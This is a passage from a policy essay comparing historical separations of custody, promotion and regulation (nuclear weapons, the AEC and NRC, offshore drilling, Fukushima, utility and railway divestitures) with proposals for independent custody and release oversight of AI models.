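An agency with its own doubts and chain of responsibility gave a new president several months to reconsider a decision he had inherited. The Joint Chiefs protested, but production was so far behind schedule that most of the delay made little difference. The Pentagon history, however, describes the effect on war plans as critical.

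In 1966 Glenn Seaborg, the Commission's chairman, offered to give up the last 1,800 weapons in its custody because keeping them no longer served any practical purpose. They were already in military storage sites, and removing the custodians would save 36 posts and $293,000 a year. Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967, ending civilian custody. By then many warheads sat on missiles in silos and submarines, and the time available for a decision had fallen from hours to minutes. Requiring a civilian to hand over each warhead first would have made those missiles useless for a quick response.

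Civilian custody did not restrain the growth of the arsenal. Lilienthal considered the military's 1949 demands for more weapons arbitrary, but presidents set the rate of production and the Commission built what they ordered. It is harder to say whether civilian custody made anyone safer. No American nuclear weapon has gone off without authorization under civilian or military custody, so the record cannot show which was better at preventing it.

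### From a separate custodian to a coded lock

Newer weapons had the nuclear material sealed inside, so nobody could store it in a separate building. The United States was also placing weapons with its allies in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft that had to be ready to take off within fifteen minutes. American custodians were supposed to keep control, but for some missiles this depended on one American officer holding one of two launch keys. Members of Congress who toured the bases in 1960 doubted that this was legal and recommended a coded lock for every weapon in NATO Europe. Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to install such locks, according to the National Security Archive.

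A **permissive action link** is a lock, built into or attached to a weapon, that stops the weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Feaver (2017), a political scientist who has studied civilian control of the arsenal, writes that these locks make the weapon inert in the hands of a thief or an unauthorised user. They separate possession of the weapon from the ability to use it, so a soldier can guard it, maintain it and load it onto an aircraft while someone far away holds the code.

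Kennedy ordered the locks for all weapons in NATO commands, American as well as allied, in The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). An attached memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four possible aims, in order of technical difficulty:

- stopping a single deranged person;
- meeting the legal and political requirements for American control;
- preventing American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority during a crisis or a battle;
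- making a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought existing safeguards already gave some protection against a deranged individual. The lock could not yet be relied on to stop captors, who might work around it given enough time, so he recommended research on weapons that would destroy themselves if anyone tried. But he expected the available equipment to deter troops from acting on their own, and he thought engineers could fit it across the European theatre by August 1964.

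The memo also explains why the military could accept the locks. Any level of command could hold the code, and in an emergency a higher headquarters could give it to the American officer beside the weapon, who would then be as ready to act as before. Civilian custodians had never been able to offer that readiness. But the protection depends entirely on who has the code.

Blair (2015), a former missile launch officer, says that until 1977 the panel that unlocked America's Minuteman missiles needed a code of eight zeros, and that the crews all knew the code and had checklist instructions to leave it in place. The Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever been used to enable or launch a missile. Blair cites a 1973 technical manual that gives eight zeros as the normal setting, and the Strategic Air Command's own history, which describes the removal of the unlock code from the launch centres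 in 1977. These documents strongly support his account, although the claim that the zeros would have stayed in place during a real launch rests partly on the crews' memories.

The Air Force made the change to save money. It wanted to employ fewer crews, which meant letting one of the two officers on duty sleep, so it needed something to replace the rule that two people must always watch each other. If Blair is right, for the ten years after 1967 no civilian had custody of some of the country's most powerful weapons, and no code was withheld from their crews. Control of those weapons therefore depended on procedures, which crews were already breaking by sleeping on duty.

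The rule that nuclear weapons could be used only on presidential order included orders that presidents had signed long in advance. Burr describes secret instructions that Eisenhower approved between 1956 and 1960, which let senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack had killed both the president and the vice president. Eisenhower separately authorised their use in the air defence of the United States.

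### Laboratories that the government owns and contractors run

The custody dispute did not change the arrangement for the laboratories. Los Alamos still operates on a wartime model that officials call government-owned, contractor-operated. The government owns the site, buildings and equipment, while a contractor appoints the managers and hires the staff, who are not civil servants. The responsible federal agency decides what work it wants, sets safety and security rules, and checks the results. It uses money from Congress to cover the contractor's costs and pay the contractor a fee.

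The model has continued under several owners and operators. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, for reasons that had little to do with weapons, and the laboratories soon passed to the new Department of Energy. AT&T, then Lockheed Martin and now Honeywell have run Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, under contract. When the contractor changes, most staff stay and work for the new one.

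Government ownership also allowed for two competing laboratories. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the physicist Edward Teller campaigned for a second weapons laboratory because he thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The Commission resisted, partly because it feared spreading scarce talent too thinly, but agreed when the Air Force showed interest in sponsoring its own laboratory. The second laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952, with the University of California as its contractor, as at Los Alamos.

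Livermore's first two test devices fizzled in 1953. It later designed the compact warhead for the navy's Polaris submarine missile, and the two laboratories became each other's most knowledgeable critics. Belfield's joint AI project would reduce several developers to one, but a single owner could still fund two laboratories to check each other's work. But the rivalry between the weapons laboratories also gave each a reason to interest the armed forces in new designs, and neither gained much by arguing that the country had enough.

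### Security failures and the agency that followed

Public ownership did not make the laboratories secure. In 1999 a committee of the House of Representatives reported that China had stolen design information about America's most advanced warheads. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist who had copied weapons codes from a classified computer network to an unclassified one and to portable tapes. Prosecutors brought 59 charges but never proved espionage. Lee spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him. The case showed that a scientist could take some of the country's most sensitive files and that investigators could not establish what had happened to them.

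In its 1999 report *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, a presidential advisory board led by former senator Warren Rudman found that the Department of Energy had so many overlapping offices that nobody was clearly responsible for security. The board recommended an agency with much more independence. Congress responded by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration, which opened in 2000 as a semi-autonomous part of the department. The energy secretary, who had opposed the idea, at first gave several officials posts in both the department and the new agency. As in 1956, one person could hold two jobs that the rules were meant to separate, and Congress soon prohibited the practice.

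The failures continued. In 2000 two hard drives with nuclear weapons data went missing at Los Alamos and turned up behind a photocopier. In 2004 the laboratory stopped most of its work to look for two missing disks. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of its store of weapons-grade uranium.

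Changing the contractor did not solve the problem either. In 2006 a company formed by the University of California, the engineering firm Bechtel and others took over Los Alamos for a much larger, performance-based fee. The laboratory later packed a drum of waste wrongly, and in 2014 the drum burst in an underground repository, closing the site for almost three years.

Later in 2014, a panel appointed by Congress and led by the industrialist Norman Augustine and the retired admiral Richard Mies concluded that the 2000 reform had failed in its existing form. The agency had its own staff for many functions, but the department kept parallel staff who could still interfere, and officials spent their time checking the laboratories' paperwork instead of judging their results. The panel wanted to return the agency to the energy secretary's direct authority. A later review by the National Academies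 and the National Academy of Public Administration found that relations with the laboratories were improving, but criticised the agency for lacking good measures of whether its changes worked.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

An inspector who counts warheads will notice if one is stolen, but a count can't detect the theft of a model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Wen Ho Lee's tapes are therefore a better guide to AI than the bombs on Guam. No one is known to have stolen a US nuclear weapon, but the United States has repeatedly lost track of nuclear information, at sites with armed guards and staff who had passed government background checks. An outside custodian of weights would have to protect information, which is the task the nuclear system handled worst.

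A warhead also deters while it sits in storage. The Commission could keep one in a bunker for years with little loss of value, and the military still needed two decades to get custody of them all. Model weights in a vault earn no money and do no research. From the first day, the developer's whole staff would put an AI custodian under the pressure for readiness that wore down the Commission.

The laboratories could lawfully supply their weapons only to the government, which also owned the laboratories, so the system never had to restrain a maker that needed to sell its product to recover its costs. The custodian and the user also had the same superior, so Truman could settle a disagreement between them in three days. A private developer that disagreed with a federal custodian could go to court, lobby Congress or take its next training run abroad.

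Some lessons still apply despite these differences, and the most useful is how the Commission lost control of the weapons in its custody. It lost practical control well before it lost legal control, when the military's 500 people were doing the work and its own eleven were supervising. A custodian of AI models that depended on the developer's engineers to run its secure site would probably lose practical control too. To prevent this, the law would have to give the custodian its own money and technical staff, and forbid it to appoint the developer's employees as its agents.

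The history of the locks is directly relevant to model locking, the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues to encrypt weights so that they work only on approved chips. It supports their basic idea that controlling a key can replace controlling an object. It also suggests asking early who holds the key, who can release it in an emergency and whether anyone has set it to zero. But a crew without the code could not use its weapon at all, whereas a developer could still use a locked model inside its own laboratory.

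Designers of such a system should also expect emergency exceptions to grow. The first plans for emergency transfer, in 1948, were a way to preserve civilian custody. By 1956, a commander could end it within hours by declaring an emergency. An AI custodian would face similar demands, for example to release a model quickly so that defenders could use it against a cyberattack, and the power to declare such an emergency would matter as much as custody.

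Finally, the division of nuclear weapons restrained the generals but not the president, to whom every institution involved answered. The president could order the Commission to give up its weapons and the military to use them. Burr points out that the president still has sole authority to order a launch, and that proposals to involve other officials or Congress have failed. A similar division of AI under a single president might stop a company's leaders from abusing a model, but it would not stop the president from doing so.

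## Agencies split because they both promoted and policed an industry

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission mainly because of its work on power stations. A 1954 law required the Commission both to encourage private companies to build reactors and to protect the public from the reactors' dangers. Two later agencies had a similar double task. The US Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and inspected the rigs. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Critics suspected all three of going easy on the dangers of a technology they wanted to succeed, and people now suspect AI developers of the same.

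### The Atomic Energy Commission

As commercial reactors grew larger in the 1960s, engineers lost confidence that the containment building, the shell around a reactor, would hold if other safeguards failed. A task force reported in 1967 that a melting core might break through it. Safety then depended on the emergency cooling system, which is supposed to flood the core with water if a pipe breaks. There was very little experimental evidence that this system would work.

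The Commission planned a test reactor in Idaho to find out. But it moved money from this and other safety research to the fast breeder, a new type of reactor that its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called "a priority national goal". Its own regulatory staff and safety advisers complained, according to an official history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over their work.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated model core that was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real one. Steam pressure kept the emergency cooling water from reaching the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the break in the pipe. Nobody had expected this result, though it proved little about power stations because the model differed from a real reactor in so many ways.

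The Commission tried to keep the tests quiet and withheld information even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. The tests came at an awkward time, because utilities wanted faster licences and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. The Commission then issued interim cooling standards before its task force had finished studying the problem.

The regulatory staff took the tests seriously and, according to the NRC history, imposed many requirements that the industry disliked. The damage from the conflict of interest came from their superiors, who set the research budget and decided when to release bad news.

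The Commission had already tried a functional separation. In 1961 it gave regulation a separate director, and in 1963 it moved the regulators to a different site, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both promotion and regulation. Public hearings on the cooling standards began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. They exposed disagreements among the Commission's experts, and in 1973 the Commission asked for a legal separation.

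The Arab oil embargo of 1973–74 made the matter urgent. Nixon wanted a new agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors and presumably do it faster, so this safety reform was partly an attempt to speed up licensing. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

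The NRC did much the same licensing and rule-making as the old regulatory staff, but it had the final word on safety, so officials promoting a reactor programme could no longer overrule it. However, the public hearings had led to the main revision of the cooling standards before the split.

The new agency soon had failures of its own. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables while using a lighted candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, including the backups. In March 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted after a valve stuck open. The emergency cooling came on as designed, but the operators could not tell from their instruments what was happening and reduced it to a trickle. The confusing control panel helped cause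 the worst accident in the American industry's history, even though the regulator had a clear safety mandate.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service in 1982, after congressional hearings about inefficiency offshore. Oil companies then moved into much deeper water. The number of producing wells in more than 1,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009. The Service had nearly the same number of inspectors there in both years, and in 2009 it had only about 60 for almost 4,000 facilities.

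The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) describes some of the results. The Service accepted a BP plan for oil spills that did not explain how to stop a deepwater blowout and listed walruses among the Gulf's marine mammals. When a consultant warned that the device meant to stop blowouts might not work in deep water, the Service required no changes. At a 2010 U.S. House hearing, a speaker said the oil companies were "essentially on the honor system" and that the Service had trouble recruiting qualified engineers.

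On 20 April 2010 a blowout at a BP well destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig, killed eleven men and released about 4.9 million barrels of oil. Within about a month Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, decided to break up the Minerals Management Service. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) interprets his decision as the government's judgment that separating the agency's functions would have made the accident less likely. Revenue collection moved to a new office in October 2010. A year later Salazar divided the rest between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which sold leases, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which inspected rigs.

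A presidential commission supported that last division. Its January 2011 report made 15 recommendations, and the first was for a safety agency completely separate from leasing, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. The commission also called "failure of industry management" the "clear root cause" of the blowout, as quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017). The two findings are compatible because a stronger regulator might have stopped BP and its contractors from causing the accident.

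Oversight became much more intensive. The government tightened its rules on well control and blowout devices, required companies to run formal safety management systems, and brought in independent checks. In 2025 it carried out about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures, according to the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, a July 2026 order. It oversaw nearly 1,300 offshore structures, an average of roughly nine inspections each. Before the disaster each inspector had more than 60 facilities to cover, though the two counts may not define a facility in the same way. Because the new rules and extra inspection capacity arrived around the same time as the new bureaus, these figures don't measure the effect of the split itself.

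### Do regulators with two jobs perform worse?

Comparing many agencies avoids part of this problem. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail*, used the White House budget office's ratings of federal programmes to compare regulators that had other duties with those that only regulated. The regulators with other duties did worse on average at meeting their goals. This is better evidence for separation than any one disaster, because Carrigan did not pick the agencies for having failed. But it is still a correlation, and agencies with mixed duties may have harder jobs.

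Carrigan nevertheless uses the Minerals Management Service to argue that combining the functions is sometimes the better choice. Tasks with conflicting goals may still need close coordination. The knowledge of a seabed that helps an agency decide where to allow drilling also helps it judge whether a well is safe. Barriers between units reduce the conflict but make it harder to share such knowledge. Revenue collection was less connected to safety work than it looked, since most of the Service's revenue staff worked in Colorado, far from the Gulf.

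Carrigan finds that political and public preferences, as well as structure, can shape an agency's priorities. If presidents, Congress and voters want more oil, a separate safety bureau will face that pressure too.

### Japan's nuclear safety agency

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which wanted more nuclear power. In September 2006 the government issued stricter earthquake guidelines, and the agency asked utilities to check their existing plants against them. The check had to cover even very unlikely tsunamis.

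Engineers at Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, took the request seriously. In *TEPCO and its governance*, Okuyama (2026) uses court records to reconstruct what followed. A government panel had said in 2002 that a tsunami earthquake of about magnitude 8 could strike anywhere along that stretch of coast. In spring 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that the resulting wave could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, which stood 10 metres above the sea.

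The engineers began to plan a breakwater and a seawall. On 31 July 2008 a senior executive, Sakae Muto, decided instead to ask a civil engineering society for more research and to leave the plant's design assumptions unchanged until it reported. One manager later testified that he "lost heart". In 2009 TEPCO also turned down a proposed cross-department team on tsunami defences. The tsunami of March 2011 flooded the plant and led to three meltdowns. The following year, TEPCO said its employees could not possibly have imagined such a wave. The public did not learn the details of the 2008 decision until the trials of 2017 to 2019.

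Much of the blame therefore belongs to the operator, but the official inquiries also described a relationship with the government that suited both sides. The Japanese parliament's commission found that TEPCO strongly influenced its regulators and then passed responsibility to them. According to an independent inquiry, government promotion of the privately run industry let companies excuse themselves by saying they had met the state's standards. **Regulatory capture** occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In Japan, the regulator's own ministry wanted the industry to grow, so the capture was not entirely TEPCO's doing.

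In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, outside the economy ministry. The new body was stricter with the industry. Around the tenth anniversary of the accident, only nine reactors had restarted. Two of those, at Sendai, were idle again because they did not comply with the new safety rules, and a court had halted a third. In 2022 the Nuclear Regulation Authority was also running a staged programme of extra inspections at TEPCO and asking the company for further corrective action. Here too, new rules and a loss of public trust in the industry accompanied the separation, so the separation can't account for all of the change.

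The Authority holds its discussions with operators in public, which makes private deals harder but also discourages honest argument. After Fukushima, operators can hardly ask for more efficient rules in front of an audience that does not trust them, so they tend to accept the Authority's demands whether or not they think them sensible. If it hears no objections, the Authority may take longer to discover its mistakes.

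### The American splits in 2025 and 2026

The offshore split lasted less than fifteen years. In April, the Department of the Interior (2026) announced that it would recombine leasing and safety, promising better coordination with no loss of protection. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order creating the Marine Minerals Administration on 10 July, as Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*.

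The order's practical argument is that two bureaus with overlapping staff had duplicate managers, computer systems and support offices. It keeps revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest. For the other functions, the Department of the Interior argues that reviewers of the Deepwater Horizon disaster mainly blamed the companies' operations, not how the government had organised the Service.

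That is a selective reading, because the presidential commission blamed the industry but still put separating safety from leasing first. Burgum kept revenue separate but merged safety with leasing, undoing the separation the commission most wanted. The order also says the merger will serve the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. The new director has nine months to settle the internal structure, including clear lines of authority for safety enforcement, so the two functions may stay partly separate within the merged agency.

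The administration also proposed cutting the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20%, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*. Democratic lawmakers asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine whether the merger was "collapsing the firewall" built after the disaster. If accidents increase, it will be hard to separate the effects of the merger from those of the cuts, just as it was hard to separate the effects of the original split from those of the reforms that came with it.

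The NRC is still a separate agency by law, but its independence has weakened. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes an executive order that directed the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. This partly restores the dual role of promoting and policing the industry that Congress ended in 1974. President Trump also dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025.

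The overhaul that followed covers 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. One proposal would drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and use fixed thresholds instead. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers supported efficient regulation but questioned whether the NRC had properly assessed the combined effect of so many changes on safety and independent oversight. Acharya (2026) reports that Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, had defended the agency's autonomy in June with the phrase "independence does not mean isolation" and said that growing demand for power required faster licensing.

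Faster licensing is not necessarily less safe, and a regulator can be needlessly slow. But the NRC is attempting all this with fewer people. GAO's *Nuclear Power* reported in September 2026 that the agency had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. In 2024 Congress gave it new powers to hire people directly and pay them more flexibly. Two years later it had not used either, though it had awarded $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people.

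### Capture without a promoter in charge

Sceptics of separation can find a good deal of support in this record. Making a regulator a separate agency does not stop the industry from hiring away its best staff, and a small agency may depend on the companies for the knowledge it needs to question them. The president or Congress can also weaken the regulator in ways the industry can't, by cutting its budget or changing its instructions. On this view, a split mostly moves the conflict of interest to a higher level of government and loses some expertise.

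Separating promotion from regulation does make pressure on the regulator easier to see. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission could underfund safety research and withhold bad test results through ordinary internal decisions, and its overseers in Congress did not know. In 2025 the White House had to issue an order to push the NRC towards promotion, and in 2026 the NRC had to propose its new rules publicly. Lawmakers therefore knew about the changes as they happened and had specific proposals to challenge, though they may well lose.

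The legal form of a split also affects how long it lasts. Salazar divided the offshore agency by secretary's order, and a later secretary reversed most of the split by order too. Congress created the NRC by statute, and the agency has lasted more than fifty years, surviving an attempt to dismantle it in the early 1980s.

### A developer or a ministry that judges its own releases

An AI developer that rules on its own releases resembles the old Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the breeder reactor. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) suggests borrowing some of independent agencies' protections. When Caputo wrote, OpenAI's chief executive appointed its Safety Advisory Group, whose members rotated every year and had no protection against dismissal, according to the paper. The board was supposed to check the chief executive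 but relied on this group for information.

Caputo would have the board ratify appointments, protect members from removal, and set aside a fund for safety work that did not depend on the company's growth. These changes would slow some decisions. They would also address the two powers that the Atomic Energy Commission's leaders misused, which were control of the money for safety research and control of bad news. But they are still a functional separation, like the one the Commission tried in the 1960s, and they depend on a board that can stand up to management. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but within days he was back and most of the directors were leaving. Caputo accepts that outside regulation would still be necessary.

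Giving the decision to a government ministry would not remove the conflict if that ministry also had to make the country a leader in AI. Officials who had promised a president a national success would have reasons to play down a worrying test result, as Seaborg's Commission did. Belfield's proposed joint training project would have the same problem unless the people who approved its releases answered to someone outside it.

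Carrigan's point about coordination limits how far a split should go. Collecting oil royalties takes little knowledge of drilling, but judging an AI model takes a lot of knowledge of how its developer trained it. A separate release authority could take over the final decision more easily than the testing that informs it, and it would still need its own engineers and regular access to the developer's researchers and test results.

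Access would have to include results the developer would rather not share. TEPCO had the 15.7-metre estimate almost three years before the tsunami, but its executives decided to wait for more research. A separate AI regulator could be in the same position as Japan's old one if developers could study alarming results indefinitely before reporting them. The law would need to require disclosure within a fixed period after the developer's own staff find a problem, even if its executives have not yet accepted the finding.

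## Railways, banks and electricity: the measured effects of separation

Carrigan compared agencies by government ratings, which are a rough guide to how well an agency does its job. There are better records of how companies perform. Congress, the courts and state regulators have made American railways, banks, telephone companies and electricity utilities give up whole lines of business. Economists have measured how separation affected costs and output in electricity and railways, and have also studied its effect on safety at nuclear power stations.

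### Three legal bars and the ways around them

Khan (2019), in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce*, traces the history of separation laws and finds that lawmakers wanted fair competition, but also resilient systems, diverse media and rules that were easy to administer.

The railway bar is the oldest of the three. By the late nineteenth century, several railways in the Pennsylvania coalfields also owned mines, so an independent mine had to ship its coal on a competitor's trains. In 1893 a House committee wrote, in a passage Khan quotes, that two producers cannot compete if one sets the other's price and output. Congress passed the "commodities clause" of the Hepburn Act in 1906, the precedent that Narechania and Sitaraman cite for separating the layers of the AI industry. From May 1908, according to the Act's text on GovInfo, no railway could carry goods across state lines if it had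 produced them, owned them or had any "direct or indirect" interest in them. Congress exempted timber and anything the railway needed for its own operations, such as coal for its locomotives.

The Supreme Court upheld the clause in 1909, including its timber exemption, as a rule that made carriers "dissociate themselves from the products which they carry", in the words of Justia's summary. But the Court read it narrowly, which left two ways around it, according to a press report of the time in Utah Digital Newspapers. A railway could carry coal from a mining company in which it held shares, and it could carry coal from its own mine if it sold the coal in good faith before loading it. The ban on owning cargo therefore became something like legal separation, with the mine in a subsidiary and the railway holding the shares. Later rulings struck down some of the more obvious shams. The historian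 LeDuc (1965), in *Carriers, Courts, and the Commodities Clause*, calls the clause's origin, interpretation and enforcement "contradictory and inconsistent".

The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 required companies that controlled two or more banks to get rid of most of their other businesses. *Tear Down This Wall* (Zywicki, 2026) opposes the separation but describes the fear behind it, that companies combining credit with commerce would become "private economic empires" and dominate whole regions. A bank that owned a steel mill, for example, could refuse loans to other mills, or keep lending to its own mill after any other bank would have stopped.

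Companies found gaps in this law too. Until 1970 it did not apply to a company with only one bank. Congress then defined a bank as an institution that both took demand deposits and made commercial loans, so companies opened "nonbank banks" that did only one of the two. Congress closed that gap in 1987 but let existing nonbank banks stay open. Commercial firms can still own an industrial loan company, a type of lender chartered mostly in Utah that does much of what a bank does. Zywicki points out that large technology firms now provide bank-like services without a charter and treats this as a reason to drop the separation, though it could equally be a reason to update the definition of a bank.

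AT&T ran most of America's local telephone lines and nearly all its long-distance service, and made the equipment for both. A rival long-distance company such as MCI could reach its customers only through AT&T's local lines. The government sued AT&T in 1974 and settled in 1982. At the start of 1984, AT&T gave up its local companies, which became seven regional firms. The settlement barred these firms from offering long-distance service and from making equipment, so that none of them would have the same reason to obstruct a rival. The court that approved it saw the alternative as a company "restrained by neither regulation nor true competition". In 1996 Congress replaced the bar with conditions under which the regional firms could offer long-distance service. One of them, SBC, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

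The railways and banks mostly got around their restrictions by exploiting how the laws defined terms. A law that barred AI developers from deploying models would have the same weakness. A developer could release a model through an affiliate in which it held shares, or sell the model to a friendly company the day before release, much as a railway could sell its coal before loading it. Drafters would have to define control broadly enough to cover shareholdings, exclusive contracts and the power to appoint managers, and keep revising the definition.

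### Two markups in place of one

Separation can raise prices even if everyone obeys the law. Suppose one company makes a product and sells it to the public. It has no rivals and no costs, and demand follows p = 100 − q, where p is the price and q is the quantity sold. The company's profit is q × (100 − q), which is highest when q is 50, so it charges 50 and earns 2,500.

Separation would turn the company into a wholesaler and a retailer, each still without rivals. If the wholesaler charges w, the retailer earns (100 − q − w) on each of the q units it sells, and its best choice is to sell (100 − w)/2 units. The wholesaler can predict this, so it can calculate its own profit as w × (100 − w)/2, which is highest when w is 50. The retailer then buys at 50 and sells only 25 units, at 75 each.

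| | One company | Two companies |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price | none | 50 |
| Retail price | 50 | 75 |
| Quantity sold | 50 | 25 |
| Wholesaler's profit | | 1,250 |
| Retailer's profit | | 625 |
| Total profit | 2,500 | 1,875 |
| Buyers' gain (what they would have paid, minus what they did pay) | 1,250 | 312.5 |

Economists call this **double marginalisation**, or double markup. Each company adds a margin without counting the sales the other loses as a result. Together, the two companies earn less than the single company did, and buyers lose most of their gain.

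The problem disappears if either side faces strong competition. With many competing retailers, the retail price would fall back to the wholesale price of 50. The two companies could also avoid the problem with a contract in which the retailer pays a fixed fee and then buys each unit at cost, or a regulator could cap the wholesale price. Double markup is therefore only a weak argument against splitting, though it is a reason to take care over prices afterwards.

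For competition advocates, the lost output is clearly a harm. People who want AI to advance more slowly may welcome it, since the split in this example halves the use of the product without a ban. But a higher price is a poor safety measure because it drives away the users with the least money, who may be schools or small hospitals, and keeps a well-funded attacker. The effect also depends on where the split falls. If a developer had to sell through a separate company, the public would pay both markups while the developer went on using its own model at cost, including to build the next one. A separate and powerful supplier of computing would also raise the price of training.

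### Utilities that sold their power stations

Most American electricity utilities once owned the power stations, the long-distance transmission lines and the local distribution wires. Independent generators needed those lines to reach customers, and the utilities often obstructed them. In 1996 the federal regulator ordered a functional separation of generation from transmission. *Divestiture Policy and Operating Efficiency in U.S. Electric Power Distribution* (Kwoka, Ozturk and Pollitt, 2008) reports that this failed to stop the utilities from exploiting their control of the grid. In 1999 the regulator therefore sought to move day-to-day control of the grid to independent operators, while the utilities kept ownership of the lines.

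A grid operator decides whose power flows over lines it does not own. An independent body could similarly decide when an AI model may be released, without owning the model or the data centre. This arrangement deserves more attention in the AI debate, which tends to focus on ownership.

Many states went further and pushed utilities to sell their power stations. Kwoka and colleagues studied how this affected the business the utilities kept, local electricity distribution, using data on 73 distribution utilities from 1994 to 2003. Of these, 28 sold most of their generating plant. Eight did so because a state ordered it, and twenty did so by choice or as part of a bargain, for example to get a merger approved. On average, the share of their electricity needs that the 28 generated themselves fell from 69% to 19%.

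Kwoka and colleagues gave each utility a yearly efficiency score between 0 and 1 by comparing its costs with those of that year's best performers, allowing for how much electricity it delivered, how many customers it served and the length of its lines. Across all 28 utilities, the sales made no clear difference to efficiency. The results look worse for the eight utilities that were forced to sell, though the size of the loss depends on the comparison. Measured against all the other utilities, their operating efficiency fell by about 4%, which could be chance. Measured against their own performance before the sales, it fell by about 20% from the second year onwards, a statistically significant result. A broader measure of costs that included new investment showed a significant loss of efficiency in both comparisons.

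The 20% figure is the most striking but also the least reliable. It comes from eight companies with no comparison group, so anything else that happened to them in those years could have contributed. *The Direct Costs and Benefits of US Electric Utility Divestitures* (Triebs and Pollitt, 2015) also explains that regulators often let utilities move costs from generation to distribution in their accounts during these reforms. A distribution business would then look less efficient even if it wasted nothing.

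To get around this, Triebs and Pollitt counted generation, transmission and distribution together. They covered 138 utilities from 1994 to 2006, including 29 that sold plants, and used the cost of purchased power to estimate what the sold plants cost to run. In their most cautious model, separation and competition together produced a loss of $16 million, less than 0.01% of the separated companies' total costs. Other reasonable assumptions about the technology gave results up to a gain of $24 billion. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a large loss than for a gain.

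Triebs and Pollitt also found that separation often did harm at first and that companies then adjusted. This may explain part of the disagreement, because the earlier study's data ended only a few years after most of the sales. Economists can also badly overestimate the cost of a split in advance. A 1989 study of integrated utilities, published before any of these sales, calculated that a typical company saved 42% of its costs by keeping generation and distribution together. Companies that later separated had no loss close to that size.

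### Nuclear reactors under new owners

The same reforms led utilities to sell almost half of America's 103 nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Under the old system, a utility could generally recover its costs from customers even if its reactor ran poorly. The new owners sold power at market prices and lost money every hour a reactor was idle.

Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time out of service. In an earlier version, they valued the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year and estimated that it avoided almost 40 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions.

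People worried at the time of the sales that owners under pressure to keep reactors running would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes in several safety measures at reactors that were sold and reactors that were not. Safety improved after the sales, while generation rose. No American reactor in either group melted down, so Hausman had to rely on lesser warning signs, which provide little evidence about the risk of a very rare disaster.

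These are the best results for separation in any of the industries here, but separation was only one of the changes. The reactors also lost their guaranteed revenue, and many joined large fleets. Three companies came to control more than a third of the country's nuclear capacity. Studies of other power stations suggest that losing guaranteed revenue mattered a great deal. Kwoka and colleagues cite one that found fuel efficiency improved by 2% at plants that changed hands, and by about the same amount at plants that stayed with their utilities but gained stronger financial incentives.

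Hausman's result also depends on an overlap between safety and profit that AI may lack. An owner who wants a reactor to run all year has good reason to prevent the faults that shut it down. An AI developer has a similar reason to prevent crashes and outages, but much less reason to hold back a model that works well and would help some of its customers do harm.

### The cost of separating track from trains

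European railways provide a second large set of comparisons. Since 1991, European law has required railways to separate their tracks from their train services, at least in their accounts. Sweden and Britain created entirely separate organisations for the two. Germany put them into different subsidiaries of one holding company, a form of legal separation. Japan's passenger railways mostly kept track and trains together.

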